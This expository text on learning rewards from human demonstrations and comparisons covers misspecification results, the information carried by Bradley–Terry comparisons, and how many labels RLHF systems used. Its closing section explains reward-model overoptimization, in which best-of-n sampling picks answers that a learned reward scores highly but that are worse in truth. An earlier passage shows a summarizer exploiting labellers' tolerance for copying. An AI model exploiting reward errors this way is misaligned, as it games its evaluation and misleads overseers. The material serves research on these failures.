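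Systematic errors can be informative too. Chan and colleagues simulated several biases on 20 random tasks with ten states, two actions and 64 possible rewards. The biases included short-sightedness, optimism, and overconfidence about controlling chance events. The learner was given the correct model of each bias. All but one of the biases, at some strength, led to better guesses about the reward than perfect rationality did. The exception was a bias that distorts how people weigh gains and losses.

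In a simulated driving task, Chan and colleagues varied how far ahead the driver planned. The driver had one of four possible rewards, which differed in how much she cared about speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever her reward, so the learner found out almost nothing about it. Drivers who planned three or five steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. After watching a driver who planned three steps ahead, the learner was as uncertain as if only two rewards were possible instead of four. Chan and colleagues suggest that training people to act short-sightedly could make their demonstrations more informative, though they tested no human subjects.

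### The wrong model of the driver

All these gains depend on a correct model. If the driver is half as noisy as the learner assumes, the learner will overestimate every difference by a factor of two. Errors of this kind don't shrink with more data.

In the earlier choice in bay 3, going north costs 0.2 points now and leads to bay 5, worth 1 point, while going east earns nothing. A driver who gives the next step only a tenth of its proper weight values north at −0.2 + 0.1 = −0.1, so she goes east. A learner that knows the cost of each move but assumes she plans perfectly infers that bay 5 is worth at most 0.2, and ten thousand more recordings only make it more confident in this wrong estimate.

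In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) note that most IRL algorithms assume an expert who is optimal, noisily rational or entropy-regularised. All three models are much simpler than people, and data simulated from them differ detectably from human data. Skalse and Abate ask which errors in the model are harmless when the learner has unlimited data. They count an error as harmless if the learned reward has the same optimal policies as the true one, or ranks all policies in the same order.

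That test can't distinguish small errors from large ones, so Skalse and Abate (2024) introduce a measure of error size in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the rewards rank all policies in the same order. The calculation first removes differences that don't affect this ranking, such as potential shaping and overall scale. They conclude that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the reward.

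A driver's choice between north and east shows how this can happen. If she goes north 50.1% of the time, a noisy-rationality model implies that she slightly prefers north. If the model is wrong by 0.2 percentage points and the learner sees 49.9%, the learner infers that she prefers east. The two rewards are exact opposites, so their distance is 1, the largest possible. Whether this matters depends on how noisy she is. At λ = 1, the two directions truly differ by only 0.004 points of reward, so going the wrong way makes almost no difference. At λ = 1,000, her choices are so erratic that the same 50.1% implies a difference of 4 points.

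A learner's wrong assumptions about a person's options can be as harmful as wrong assumptions about how she plans. Skalse and Abate cite Freedman and colleagues, who found that wrong assumptions about options are catastrophic in some cases. If the driver has never heard of a shortcut but the learner assumes she could have taken it, her long route looks like a preference for driving.

Hong and colleagues are more optimistic, although they begin with a worst case. They study continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel. Given any set of recordings and any model of the driver, they construct a true driver who is almost identical to the model in every situation, but for whom the inferred reward is badly wrong. This driver differs from the model only at the exact angles in the recordings. She hardly ever repeats an exact angle, so the difference has almost no effect on how she drives,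 but it completely changes how likely the recordings are under each reward. Hong and colleagues consider this case contrived and unlikely in practice.

They then prove that if the choice probabilities depend smoothly enough on the reward, the expected squared error in the reward parameters is at most a constant times the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's choices and the real person's, taken over the situations that the person actually encounters. Halving this divergence with a better model of the person therefore halves the bound on the error.

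Their experiments support this. They tested three small grid worlds, where the simulated person underestimated the chance of slipping or was short-sighted, and three versions of a spacecraft-landing game. A small error in the learner's model of the person never led to a large error in the inferred reward. They also recorded ten people playing the landing game and trained a policy to copy them. The players tended to crash because they didn't compensate for gravity. The learner's estimate of where the players were trying to land steadily improved as its model of them moved from a near-perfect player towards this copied policy.

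Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward fits the data best, which is rarely true, and that they measure error by the distance between reward parameters. Two rewards with similar parameters can still rank policies in opposite orders. Each experiment also had only one unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad. In a warehouse with 800 unknown rewards, a wrong model of the human can distort the learner's estimates in far more ways.

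Results from Chan and colleagues fall between these two positions. When their learner treated a systematically biased person as noisily rational, its guesses about the reward could be worse than if it had ignored her behaviour. When it assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength, it often did much better than when it assumed noisy rationality. Confusing two kinds of short-sightedness also did little harm. So a rough model of the bias may be enough, as long as someone knows which kind of bias it is. Hong and colleagues describe a simple navigation task in which their own smoothness condition fails, and warn that anyone who relies on their guarantee in such a case could get a catastrophically wrong reward without noticing.

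## How many comparisons does learning from preferences need?

A driver who plans badly may still recognise the better of two recorded routes. If she compares routes instead of driving them, the learner doesn't need a model of how she plans, but it does need a model of how she judges. Most of the theory uses the *Bradley–Terry model*. If routes A and B earn returns of R(A) and R(B), the probability that she prefers A is

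P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))).

This is the noisily rational driver's curve at λ = 1, applied to finished routes. If two routes are equally good, she picks each half the time. She picks the better one 73% of the time if it is better by one point, and 99.3% of the time if it is better by five. If all returns doubled and she also became twice as noisy, her answers wouldn't change, so the learner can only measure rewards relative to her noise.

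### What her answers identify

The formula depends only on the difference between the two returns, so her answers determine the reward at most up to a constant, as Shi, Liang and colleagues note in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026). This can be an advantage over ratings. If one judge marks every route two points lower than another, their ratings conflict but their comparisons agree. But a mark out of ten can carry 3.3 bits of information, and a comparison at most one. Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026), in *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, describe comparisons as often more reliable than ratings, even if less informative.

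The judge's errors are useful, as the expert's were in demonstrations. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) proves that if the judge always picks the better of two recorded routes, her answers may not determine the optimal policy. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually comparisons.) Suppose a slow route always delivers late, while a fast one delivers early 70% of the time and otherwise gets stuck. An early delivery is worth 1 point and getting stuck is worth 0. The fast route is better on average if a late delivery is worth 0.5, but the slow one is better if it is worth 0.9. In both cases, a perfect judge of single recordings prefers early to late and late to stuck. A Bradley–Terry judge prefers early to late 62% of the time in the first case and 52% in the second, and about 550 answers are enough to tell the two cases apart. Amin and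 Singh could learn such values from a perfect expert because they offered her gambles, whereas a recording of a finished route shows only one outcome.

The learner also has to know the curve that turns differences into probabilities. Wang and colleagues prove that the optimal policy can remain undetermined even if only two curves are possible.

### At most one bit per answer

With k comparisons between two options, the learner can see at most 2ᵏ different sequences of answers, and it picks one reward for each sequence. It therefore needs at least log₂ N comparisons to single out one of N candidate rewards. That means 20 comparisons for a million candidates and 40 for a trillion, even if the driver never makes a mistake.

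Ranking n routes means identifying one of n! possible orders, which takes at least 22 comparisons for ten routes and 525 for 100. Adding routes to the ranking one at a time, using binary search to find each one's place, comes close to this, with at most 25 comparisons for ten routes and 573 for 100. Asking about every pair would take 45 and 4,950. In general, ranking n routes without noise takes about n log₂ n comparisons, while finding only the best takes n − 1.

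Most answers carry less than one bit. If the learner is already 99% sure what the driver will say, and that confidence is justified, her answer carries only about 0.08 bits on average. If the learner has no idea which route is better but she picks the better one only 52.5% of the time, her answer carries about 0.002 bits. At that rate, identifying one of a million rewards takes at least 11,000 comparisons, instead of the 20 needed at one bit per answer. The most useful questions are those she can answer easily but the learner can't easily predict.

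### Which route is better, and by how much

If two routes differ by a small amount g, the driver picks the better one with probability of about ½ + g/4. Finding out which is better is then the coin problem from the first section, with a bias of g/4, and a majority vote needs about 22/g² answers to be right 99% of the time. The learner may also want to know how much better the route is. The table gives the cost of each under the Bradley–Terry model, with 99% confidence for the third column and 95% for the last:

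| Difference in return | She picks the better route | Answers to find the better route | Answers to measure the difference to within 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 2,200 | 62 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 90 | 65 |
| 1 | 73% | 23 | 78 |
| 2 | 88% | 7 | 150 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 1 | 2,300 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 1 | 340,000 |

As the difference between two routes grows, it becomes easier to notice but harder to measure, because the curve flattens. She picks the better route 99.3% of the time when the difference is 5 and 99.75% when it is 6. Theorists call the inverse of the curve's slope κ. It is 4 for equal routes, 150 for a difference of 5, 22,000 for 10 and about 490 million for 20. Measuring a difference to within ε takes on the order of κ/ε² answers.

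The 2,200 answers in the first row are often not worth collecting, since confusing the two routes loses only a tenth of a point. Large differences matter more. When the cart may skid, the planner needs an estimate of how bad bay 9 is, not just its rank below the dock.

### Rewards built from a few features

Asking about every pair of routes separately would be hopeless in a large task. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume, like Abbeel and Ng, that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features. In the simplest version, a person compares two actions in the same state, such as two answers to the same question. The learner chooses the weights that make her answers most likely. Up to a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, the number of comparisons it needs is of order

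Λ²d/ε².

Neither the number of states nor the number of actions appears. Λ measures coverage, or how well the compared pairs vary in the features that matter for the best policy. If the two routes in every pair spend the same amount of time at the dock, no answer depends on the weight of the dock, and Λ can be infinite. If the times at the dock differ by a tenth of a step instead of a whole step, estimating that weight takes about 100 times as many answers.

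Zhu and colleagues also prove that, with more than six features, any method needs at least order Λ²d/ε² comparisons in the worst case. Unlike the main lower bounds for IRL, this one is a bound on the number of human judgements. With ten features, Λ = 2 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 4,000, ignoring constants. The exponential factor appears only in the upper bound, so this result doesn't show that the factor is necessary.

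Planning with the most likely weights can still go badly wrong. Suppose one unusual route appears in only one of 1,000 comparisons and wins by luck. Its most likely reward is then as high as the model allows, so the planner may choose it every day. A *pessimistic* planner scores each policy by its lowest value under any weights that fit the answers reasonably well, so a route that rarely appears gets a low score. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four actions in which planning with the most likely weights loses at least 0.1 on average for any number of comparisons above one, while the pessimistic planner's loss shrinks as 1/√n with n comparisons.

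A person can also rank several options at once. A full ranking of four answers carries up to 4.6 bits of information. For InstructGPT, a 2022 language model, OpenAI split such rankings into pairs and treated each pair as a separate comparison. Zhu and colleagues prove that this works but uses a large set of rankings less efficiently than fitting a model of whole rankings. Wang and colleagues show that ranking K options can cut the number of questions by a factor proportional to K, but only by showing the judge several copies of the same two routes and treating her verdicts as independent. They think a real person is unlikely to judge the copies independently.

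A learner without a list of features may assume only that similar situations have similar rewards. Pavlovic and colleagues prove that one comparison per round is enough to approach the best policy in this setting. The speed depends on a smoothness parameter β. For β = 3, their bound on the average loss falls as the sixth root of the number of rounds, so halving the bound takes 64 times as many comparisons. For very smooth rewards, the bound falls at close to the usual square-root rate, and halving it takes about four times as many.

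### Seeing every step but not the whole route

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, allow any class of reward functions, including neural networks. Their learner has a fixed set of route pairs with the driver's answers, and works as follows:

1. It finds the reward in the class that makes her answers most likely.
2. It keeps every reward that explains the answers almost as well.
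3. It chooses the policy with the largest guaranteed advantage over a reference, such as the recorded routes, under the least favourable reward it has kept.

The reference is necessary because the answers only determine differences. If the learner knows how the cart moves, the number of comparisons is at most of order

C²κ² log(N/δ)/ε²,

where N is the effective number of candidate rewards and C measures coverage. With a million candidates, C = 1, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and returns between 0 and 1, this is about 43,000, leaving out constants. If returns range from 0 to 5, κ rises from 5 to 150 and the formula gives 38 million. This range often matters more than the number of candidates, since a trillion candidates would only raise the first figure to about 79,000.

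Coverage is harder to achieve with comparisons of whole routes than with rewards at each step. Suppose the cart goes north or east at each of two steps. Half of the recorded routes go north and then east, and the other half go east and then north, so each action appears at each step in half of the recordings. The driver finds the two kinds of route equally good. That would be true if the choices didn't matter to her, if north were one point better than east at both steps, or if it were one point worse. The learner therefore can't tell whether going north twice is the best route or the worst, and more comparisons of the same recordings won't help.

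Zhan and colleagues prove this in general. In some problems, every learner loses a fixed amount however many comparisons it has, even if the recordings cover each step of the best policy well. A guarantee requires coverage of whole routes, which can be exponentially harder. If each of the best policy's actions appears in the recordings half as often as under that policy, independently at each step, the per-step ratio is 2, but the ratio for a 20-step route is 2²⁰, about a million. Much less coverage can be enough when the reward has few features, because the learner can combine evidence from different routes.

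The learner can also ask about single actions, such as "From here, would you go north or east?" Zhan and colleagues assume that the driver answers according to how well each action would turn out if the cart drove optimally afterwards. The learner then only needs good coverage of individual situations. The numbers in the formula also become smaller, because the returns of two actions usually differ by much less than those of two whole routes. However, the driver has to work out the best continuation herself, so this method again relies on a model of how she plans.

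### Judgements and practice runs

A learner that can drive the cart can produce new routes for the driver to compare. In *Dueling RL* (2021), Pacchiano, Saha and Lee let the learner run two policies in each round. It discards policies that are clearly worse than others, then picks the two remaining policies whose comparison would reduce its uncertainty most. If it knows how the cart moves, its total loss over T rounds grows as κd√T for a reward with d features, so its average loss falls below ε after about κ²d²/ε² comparisons, regardless of the number of states and actions.

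If the learner does not know the floor, the bound again depends on S and A, because the driver judges a pair in every round, including the extra rounds the learner needs to explore the floor.

Wang and colleagues separate the two costs. They place an interface between the driver and any standard reinforcement learning algorithm:

1. The algorithm explores as usual and, whenever it needs a reward, asks the interface for one.
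2. The interface keeps a set of candidate rewards that fit the driver's answers so far. If all of them nearly agree, it returns their value without asking her.
3. If they disagree, she compares the new case with a fixed reference case many times. The interface converts the share of times she prefers it into a reward difference.
4. It removes the candidates that don't fit and continues.

Learning from comparisons takes as many environment episodes as learning from the true reward. The number of comparisons depends on how complex the reward is and how accurately it must be learned, but not on how many episodes the algorithm runs. For tabular rewards, the upper bounds are of order H³SA/ε² episodes and H²S²A²κ²/ε² comparisons, where each comparison is between single steps, not whole trajectories.

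This doesn't make the human's share of the work small. In the warehouse with ε = 1, the formulas give 320,000 episodes and at least 10 million comparisons, leaving out constants and logarithms. The number of comparisons is probably far too high. The table has 40 rewards, and comparing each with a reference until it is accurate to within ε/H would take on the order of SAH²κ/ε² comparisons, or about 80,000. The extra factors in the formula come at least partly from using a method designed to handle any class of rewards. If the reward depends on three known features, the factor S²A² = 1,600 shrinks to about 9, and stays there even if the warehouse grows to a thousand bays.

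All of this assumes that the driver has a reward. Wang and colleagues cite experiments from 1969 in which people's preferences formed cycles, so no reward could explain them. For such cases, they look for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any other policy. Such a policy always exists, although it may have to choose at random.

### Staying close to a reference policy

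Developers of language models usually don't want the policy with the highest learned reward. They want one that scores well and stays close to a *reference policy*, typically the same model before this stage of training. The objective is the expected reward minus 1/η times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference policy, so a small η keeps the new policy close. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, state the optimal policy for this objective. It multiplies the reference policy's probability for each answer by exp(η × reward) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. (They also prove that protecting the people in the data with added noise adds a further term to the loss.)

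With this objective, the number of comparisons can grow as 1/ε instead of 1/ε². *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves this for Bradley–Terry judges and for judges whose preferences don't come from a reward. Earlier papers had reached the same rate for Bradley–Terry judges with more complicated algorithms. Wu and colleagues' algorithm uses its best estimate directly, without the pessimism that Zhu and colleagues needed.

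To see why the rate improves, suppose two answers are equally good and equally likely under the reference policy, and η = 5. A learner that wrongly rates one of them 0.1 higher gives it a probability of 62% instead of 50%, and loses about 0.006 on the combined objective. If its error is only 0.01, it loses about 0.00006. Reducing the error tenfold takes about 100 times as many comparisons, but it also reduces the loss by a factor of about 100, so the loss shrinks as 1/n. Without the KL term, the learner puts all the probability on the answer it rates higher. A small error can change which answer that is, so in the worst case the loss shrinks only as fast as the error does.

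The KL term also solves the coverage problem. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy never makes an answer more than exp(η) times as likely as the reference policy does. Samples from the reference policy therefore cover every policy that could be optimal. If an unusual answer wins a comparison by chance, that can't make the learner choose it all the time.

However, ε now measures the distance from the best policy that stays close to the reference. If one of two answers is better by 0.1, the optimal policy for η = 5 still gives the worse one 38% of the time. A larger η reduces this loss, but the bound from Wu and colleagues contains a factor of exp(η). With two answers that are equally likely under the reference policy, the KL term can lower the expected reward by up to about 0.28/η. Keeping this loss below 0.01 requires η = 28, and exp(28) is more than a trillion. The faster rate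 reduces the number of comparisons needed to improve a good model a little, but not the number needed to find the best possible policy.

### Choosing which pairs to show

So far, the number of comparisons has been much larger than log₂ N, partly because answers are noisy and partly because many questions are redundant. Suppose the driver never errs, and the only unknown is how many seconds of delay, between 0 and 100, she would accept to keep clear of bay 9. Binary search, as with the gambles, finds the number to within a second in seven answers. Random pairs require about 200 answers, because the learner could have predicted most of them from earlier ones.

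With noisy answers and several features, the same idea becomes *experimental design*, in which the learner looks for pairs whose features differ in directions that earlier pairs covered poorly. This is harder for routes than for single answers, because the learner can only show routes that some policy produces and so can't choose the differences freely. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) point out in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that finding the two policies whose comparison would be most informative is computationally intractable even in small tasks.

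Their own method replaces that search with a random draw. In each round, it estimates the feature weights and draws a random set of weights around the estimate, with a wider spread where it is less certain. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then finds a good policy for those weights, and the driver compares a route from this policy with one from the previous round. A second version collects a batch of route pairs and asks only about the most informative ones. One or more drivers can judge the whole batch at once, so training doesn't have to pause for each answer. In simulations, the second version performed about as well as the first with significantly fewer questions, and both were competitive with learning from the true reward.

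For an average loss of ε, the first version needs on the order of κd³/ε² comparisons, compared with κ²d²/ε² for Pacchiano and colleagues. With d = 10 features and κ = 150, the new bound is 15 times lower. With κ = 5, it is twice as high, but the new method has the advantage of being computationally feasible.

### Several judges who are slightly wrong

A company may use several people or other AI models as judges. Shi and colleagues study M judges who each answer every question over K rounds. They assume that each judge's answer probabilities deviate from those of an ideal judge by a total of at most ω over all rounds. If a judge is off by 0.5 percentage points in each of 10,000 rounds, the total is 50.

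No method can guarantee a total loss below the order of √(K/M) or below the order of ω, whichever is larger. A method from the same paper achieves √(K/M) + ω, apart from constants and logarithms. With 10,000 rounds and ω = 50, leaving these out, the two terms are:

| Judges | Loss from random noise, √(K/M) | Loss from systematic error, ω |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 |
| 4 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 10 | 50 |

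Four judges halve the noise, but adding more mainly reduces the noise further, when it is already smaller than the systematic error. Neither extra judges nor extra rounds remove the systematic error. If each judge stays off by 0.5 points, ω grows in proportion to K, and the average loss per round stays on the order of 0.005 or higher.

Pooling all the answers as if they came from the ideal judge can be much worse. Shi and colleagues construct a case where the total loss is of order ω√K, which is 5,000 with these numbers. Their method avoids this by giving the comparisons different weights, which keeps systematic errors from building up in the estimate.

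The analysis makes a strong assumption that there is a single ideal judge. If the driver cares about speed and the safety officer cares about bay 9, each may be answering correctly by their own standards. The analysis still treats at least one of them as wrong, and the choice of ideal judge determines which.

### Comparisons or demonstrations

A comparison isn't always less work than a demonstration. In the warehouse, the driver has to watch two whole routes to give one answer, and that answer can carry much less information than a route she drives herself. Comparisons make more sense if she can judge a route at a glance, or for tasks like essay writing, where reading two essays is much easier than writing one.

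Demonstrations are the better choice for high accuracy if the person never errs and the true reward is on a known list. The number of demonstrations needed then grows as 1/ε, while the number of comparisons needed without a KL term grows as 1/ε². But comparisons can lead to a policy that the person couldn't carry out herself, provided that the compared routes cover that policy.

Demonstrations and comparisons can also complement each other. In the breakfast example (muffin 1, cake 0.99, soup −1), a perfect expert's first breakfast shows that nothing beats the muffin, but her breakfasts never show that the soup is worse than the cake. A Bradley–Terry judge can show that in about seven answers, but would need about 220,000 to show that the muffin is better than the cake. Together, one breakfast and about seven answers are enough to put the three in order.

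This example assumes that the expert chooses her breakfast perfectly but judges pairs noisily. If she is equally noisy in both, she takes the muffin 47% of the time, the cake 47% and the soup 6%, so her breakfasts show that she dislikes soup. Each breakfast is then a comparison of three options in which the learner sees only the winner. Zhu and colleagues use this connection to analyse demonstrations and comparisons with the same mathematics. They treat a recorded route, for example, as the winner of a comparison against every other route the driver could have taken.

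*A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues) combines demonstrations and comparisons without assuming any formula for the noise in the driver's choices. Linear inequalities describe the set of rewards under which the expert's demonstrated behaviour is nearly optimal. The return of a recorded route is a sum of rewards, so the driver's preference for one route over another adds one more linear inequality. A computer can handle thousands of these efficiently. A reward of zero everywhere explains any demonstration, but it no longer fits if the learner requires the preferred route to score higher by some margin.

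An inequality shows only which route she chose, though, not how often she would choose it again. It therefore leaves out the information needed to decide between the fast route and the slow one, because the best policy depended on how much worse a late delivery was than an early one.

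## How much human feedback do working systems use, and what does more of it buy?

The formulas can give numbers of comparisons in the millions, even for a warehouse with ten bays. People who build working systems have used far fewer, teaching simulated robots with several hundred answers and language models with several tens of thousands. More answers help, but the gains shrink quickly. A reward model that predicts people's answers well on average can still go badly wrong when a computer searches hard for whatever the model scores highest.

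### From 700 answers to 33,000 rankings

In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, people watched pairs of clips of a simulated robot, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better clip in each pair. A model learned to predict a reward from these choices, and a standard algorithm trained the robot on that reward. With 700 answers per task, each taking three to five seconds, the robots performed nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. Human answers were more useful than answers computed from the true reward on one task, and between half as useful and equally useful on the others.

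The learner received 5,500 answers for each of seven Atari games. It made substantial progress on most of them, but with human answers it never beat the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge. At the US minimum wage, 5,000 answers cost about $36, compared with about $25 for the computing. The researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which nobody had written a reward. This took 900 answers and less than an hour.

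In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. To make its stories happier or more vivid, they asked people to pick the best of four continuations. After training on 5,000 such choices, people preferred the new model's text to the original's 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for vividness. Training on 20,000 choices hardly helped further, as people preferred the resulting model's text to that of the 5,000-choice model only 52% or 53% of the time.

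Summaries were harder, and after 60,000 labels the model had mostly learned to copy. It copied whole sentences 71% of the time from posts on the discussion site Reddit and 98% of the time from news articles. The labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for the posts and 84% for the articles, but they liked the first three sentences of the original text slightly better than the model's summaries. Ziegler and colleagues had told the labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and suspect that some checked for copying because it is a quick way to check accuracy. On four-way comparisons of Reddit summaries, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time and with the labellers 46% of the time. More labels of this kind would have taught the model the labellers' shortcut more precisely.

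Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained and monitored their labellers much more closely, and the labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. Their dataset has 64,832 comparisons, and labelling the training set took thousands of hours. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on this feedback beat the human-written summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only to imitate human summaries.

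Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI built InstructGPT from its earlier model GPT-3, using about 40 contractors. The training data had two human parts:

- 12,725 demonstrations, in which a person wrote a good answer to a prompt. This overstates the writing involved, since the researchers made several training examples out of some of the contractors' instructions.
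- 33,207 prompts for which a person ranked between four and nine of the model's answers.

Reinforcement learning used another 31,144 prompts, which needed no human labels. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

The answers in these projects can't contain much information. A choice between two summaries carries at most one bit, and a judgment of two clips carries at most two, because people could also call the clips equal or impossible to compare.

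| What people did | Number of answers | Most information they can carry, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Compared clips of a robot (2017) | 700 | 1,400 |
| Compared clips of an Atari game (2017) | 5,500 | 11,000 |
| Picked the best of four continuations (2019) | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Picked the better of two summaries (2020) | 64,832 | 65,000 |
| Ranked up to nine answers (2022) | 33,207 | 613,000 |

### Labels written by AI models

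Some newer collections are several hundred times larger because language models write most of the labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) introduces 40 million preference pairs, 26 million of them curated. Language models judged most of the pairs, while people guided them and supervised quality. The reward models trained on this data have between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. Averaged over seven benchmarks, one with 1.7 billion parameters beat the best earlier reward model, which had 70 billion.

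A count of AI labels doesn't measure human effort. An AI judge can only pass on what it has learned about people from its training and the guidance it gets. If the judge has a systematic bias, all 26 million labels may share it, and adding more won't remove it, just as adding judges did not remove a shared error in the analysis by Shi and colleagues.

Even reward models trained directly on human answers pick up such biases. Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to improve summaries with small edits. When the edit made a summary shorter, other people preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, but the largest reward model tested rated it higher only 62.6% of the time, because the model was biased toward length. Using that model as a judge would pass its bias on to the next model.

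### Why so few answers can be enough

A simulated robot can be in infinitely many positions, yet 700 comparisons were enough to train it. This doesn't contradict the formula that gave 10 million for the warehouse, because the formula is an upper bound, but the gap is large and has several causes.

The robots learned how their bodies move from practice in a simulator, not from people. An agent that learned to drive alongside other cars in the game Enduro used about 1,300 human answers and 4 million frames of play. Language models don't need a simulator, because writing text involves no unknown transitions.

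The robots' true rewards were also simple. They were quadratic functions of quantities such as distance and speed, so fairly few coefficients determined them.

Essay quality is not a quadratic function of any obvious features, and a model that judges it relies mostly on pretraining on large amounts of text. InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters, or 96 billion bits at 16 bits each. The labellers' rankings contain at most 613,000 bits, so nearly everything in the reward model must have come from GPT-3's earlier training. The rankings could only adjust it, for example by showing which of the distinctions it could already make mattered to the labellers.

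Several results fit this account. Stiennon and colleagues trained a reward model only on summaries of Reddit posts, and it agreed with people about summaries of news articles 66.5% of the time, compared with 66.9% agreement between two labellers. InstructGPT sometimes followed instructions in languages other than English, although over 96% of its training instructions were in English. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), people wrote comments on only 100 summaries, and a language model used the comments to rewrite them. After the model was fine-tuned on the best rewrites, its summaries beat human-written ones 51% of the time, plus or minus five points.

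Pretraining is only part of the explanation, because the kind of task the labels cover also matters. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, with about a million examples each. Both models did slightly worse on customers' prompts than one trained on the 12,725 demonstrations. The public collections consist largely of tasks that are easy to grade automatically, while customers mostly wanted help with writing and ideas.

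The lower bounds also come from problems designed to be hard, like the tilted-action warehouse with its 180 unrelated places to check. Ordinary prompts are more closely related, since someone who dislikes an invented fact in one summary will probably dislike one in the next.

Finally, the developers had a much easier goal than recovering the feasible set. InstructGPT only had to be better than GPT-3, and it still made up facts and failed to notice false premises in questions. In 85% of comparisons, people preferred the 175-billion-parameter version to GPT-3, but that doesn't show how far it was from the best possible model.

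### When the base model can't find the answer

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) gives the exact dependence on the starting model for a simplified language model. Each question has one correct answer of N tokens, and a checker reports only whether a complete answer is right. Each check is a *reward query*. A computer can often check answers in mathematics and programming, but where only a person can judge, each query is a piece of human feedback.

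The learner uses a *policy gradient* method. It writes an answer and submits it to the checker. If the answer is right, the learner becomes more likely to give it again. If the answer is wrong, nothing changes, so the learner can't improve on a question until it happens to get it right. This takes about 1/α attempts if the pretrained base model gives the correct answer with probability α.

To reach an error rate of ε, a version of this method needs on the order of

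(1/α + 1/ε)/γ²

reward queries, ignoring logarithms. The margin γ measures how clearly the model's features separate the correct next token from the others. With γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives 20,000 queries if the base model is right 1% of the time, and 100 million if it is right once in a million attempts. If it has no idea at all and the answer has ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁴⁷ answers to try.

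Because real questions differ in difficulty, α is roughly the probability of success that the base model exceeds on all but a share ε of them. Suppose the base model has a fair chance on 95% of questions and practically none on the rest. Reducing the error to 5% then takes few queries, but reducing it further can take a number that grows exponentially with the length of the answers. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that no other learner can do much better in the worst case with this kind of feedback. A cleverer form of pretraining cannot remove the barrier in general either.

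Qwen3-8B, an open language model, showed a similar pattern on a set of mathematics problems. Further training raised its chance of a correct answer on many problems, but on one group, both the base model and the trained one had an estimated chance of zero.

With feedback during the answer, the learner needs far fewer queries. If the checker indicates after each token whether the answer is still on track, the learner can look for the right tokens one at a time. The worst-case number of queries is then of order (Nk + 1/ε)/γ², where k is the vocabulary size. For ten tokens this is about 50 million, which is still large.

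The analysis covers only models whose features stay fixed and questions with a single correct answer. It implies that the amount of human feedback one system needed is a poor guide to how much another will need. For example, 33,000 rankings were enough to improve GPT-3, but GPT-3 could already write passable answers for people to rank.

### What more comparisons buy

Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Each doubling of the data raised the share of human choices that the model predicted correctly by about 1.1 percentage points, and each doubling of the model's size raised it by about 1.8 points. Going from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons therefore raised accuracy by about 3.3 points. At the same rate, the next 3.3 points would take nearly 450,000 more comparisons.

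The rate can't continue for long, because people disagree with each other. InstructGPT's labellers agreed on about 73% of comparisons. Its reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of new answers from labellers whose other answers were in the training data, and 69.6% of answers from labellers who weren't in it.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons helped, but repeating the same comparisons four times did not. Larger reward models should have better features, but they didn't need many fewer comparisons to pass this threshold. This is some evidence that pretraining is not the whole explanation, although Gao and colleagues mention that the result contradicts other findings inside OpenAI.

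### Accurate on average and unsafe to optimise

A reward model's accuracy on typical pairs of answers is weak evidence of its accuracy on the answers an optimiser will pick. Suppose the true scores of a language model's answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One answer in 10,000 is strange and worth 0, but the reward model scores it just above 1 and scores every other answer exactly right. The reward model's average error is about 0.0001, and it ranks 99.98% of random pairs correctly, but an optimiser that finds the answer with the highest reward will pick a strange one.

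Now let the system write n answers and return the one with the highest learned score. This is *best-of-n sampling*.

| Answers to choose from (n) | Average learned score | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.37 |

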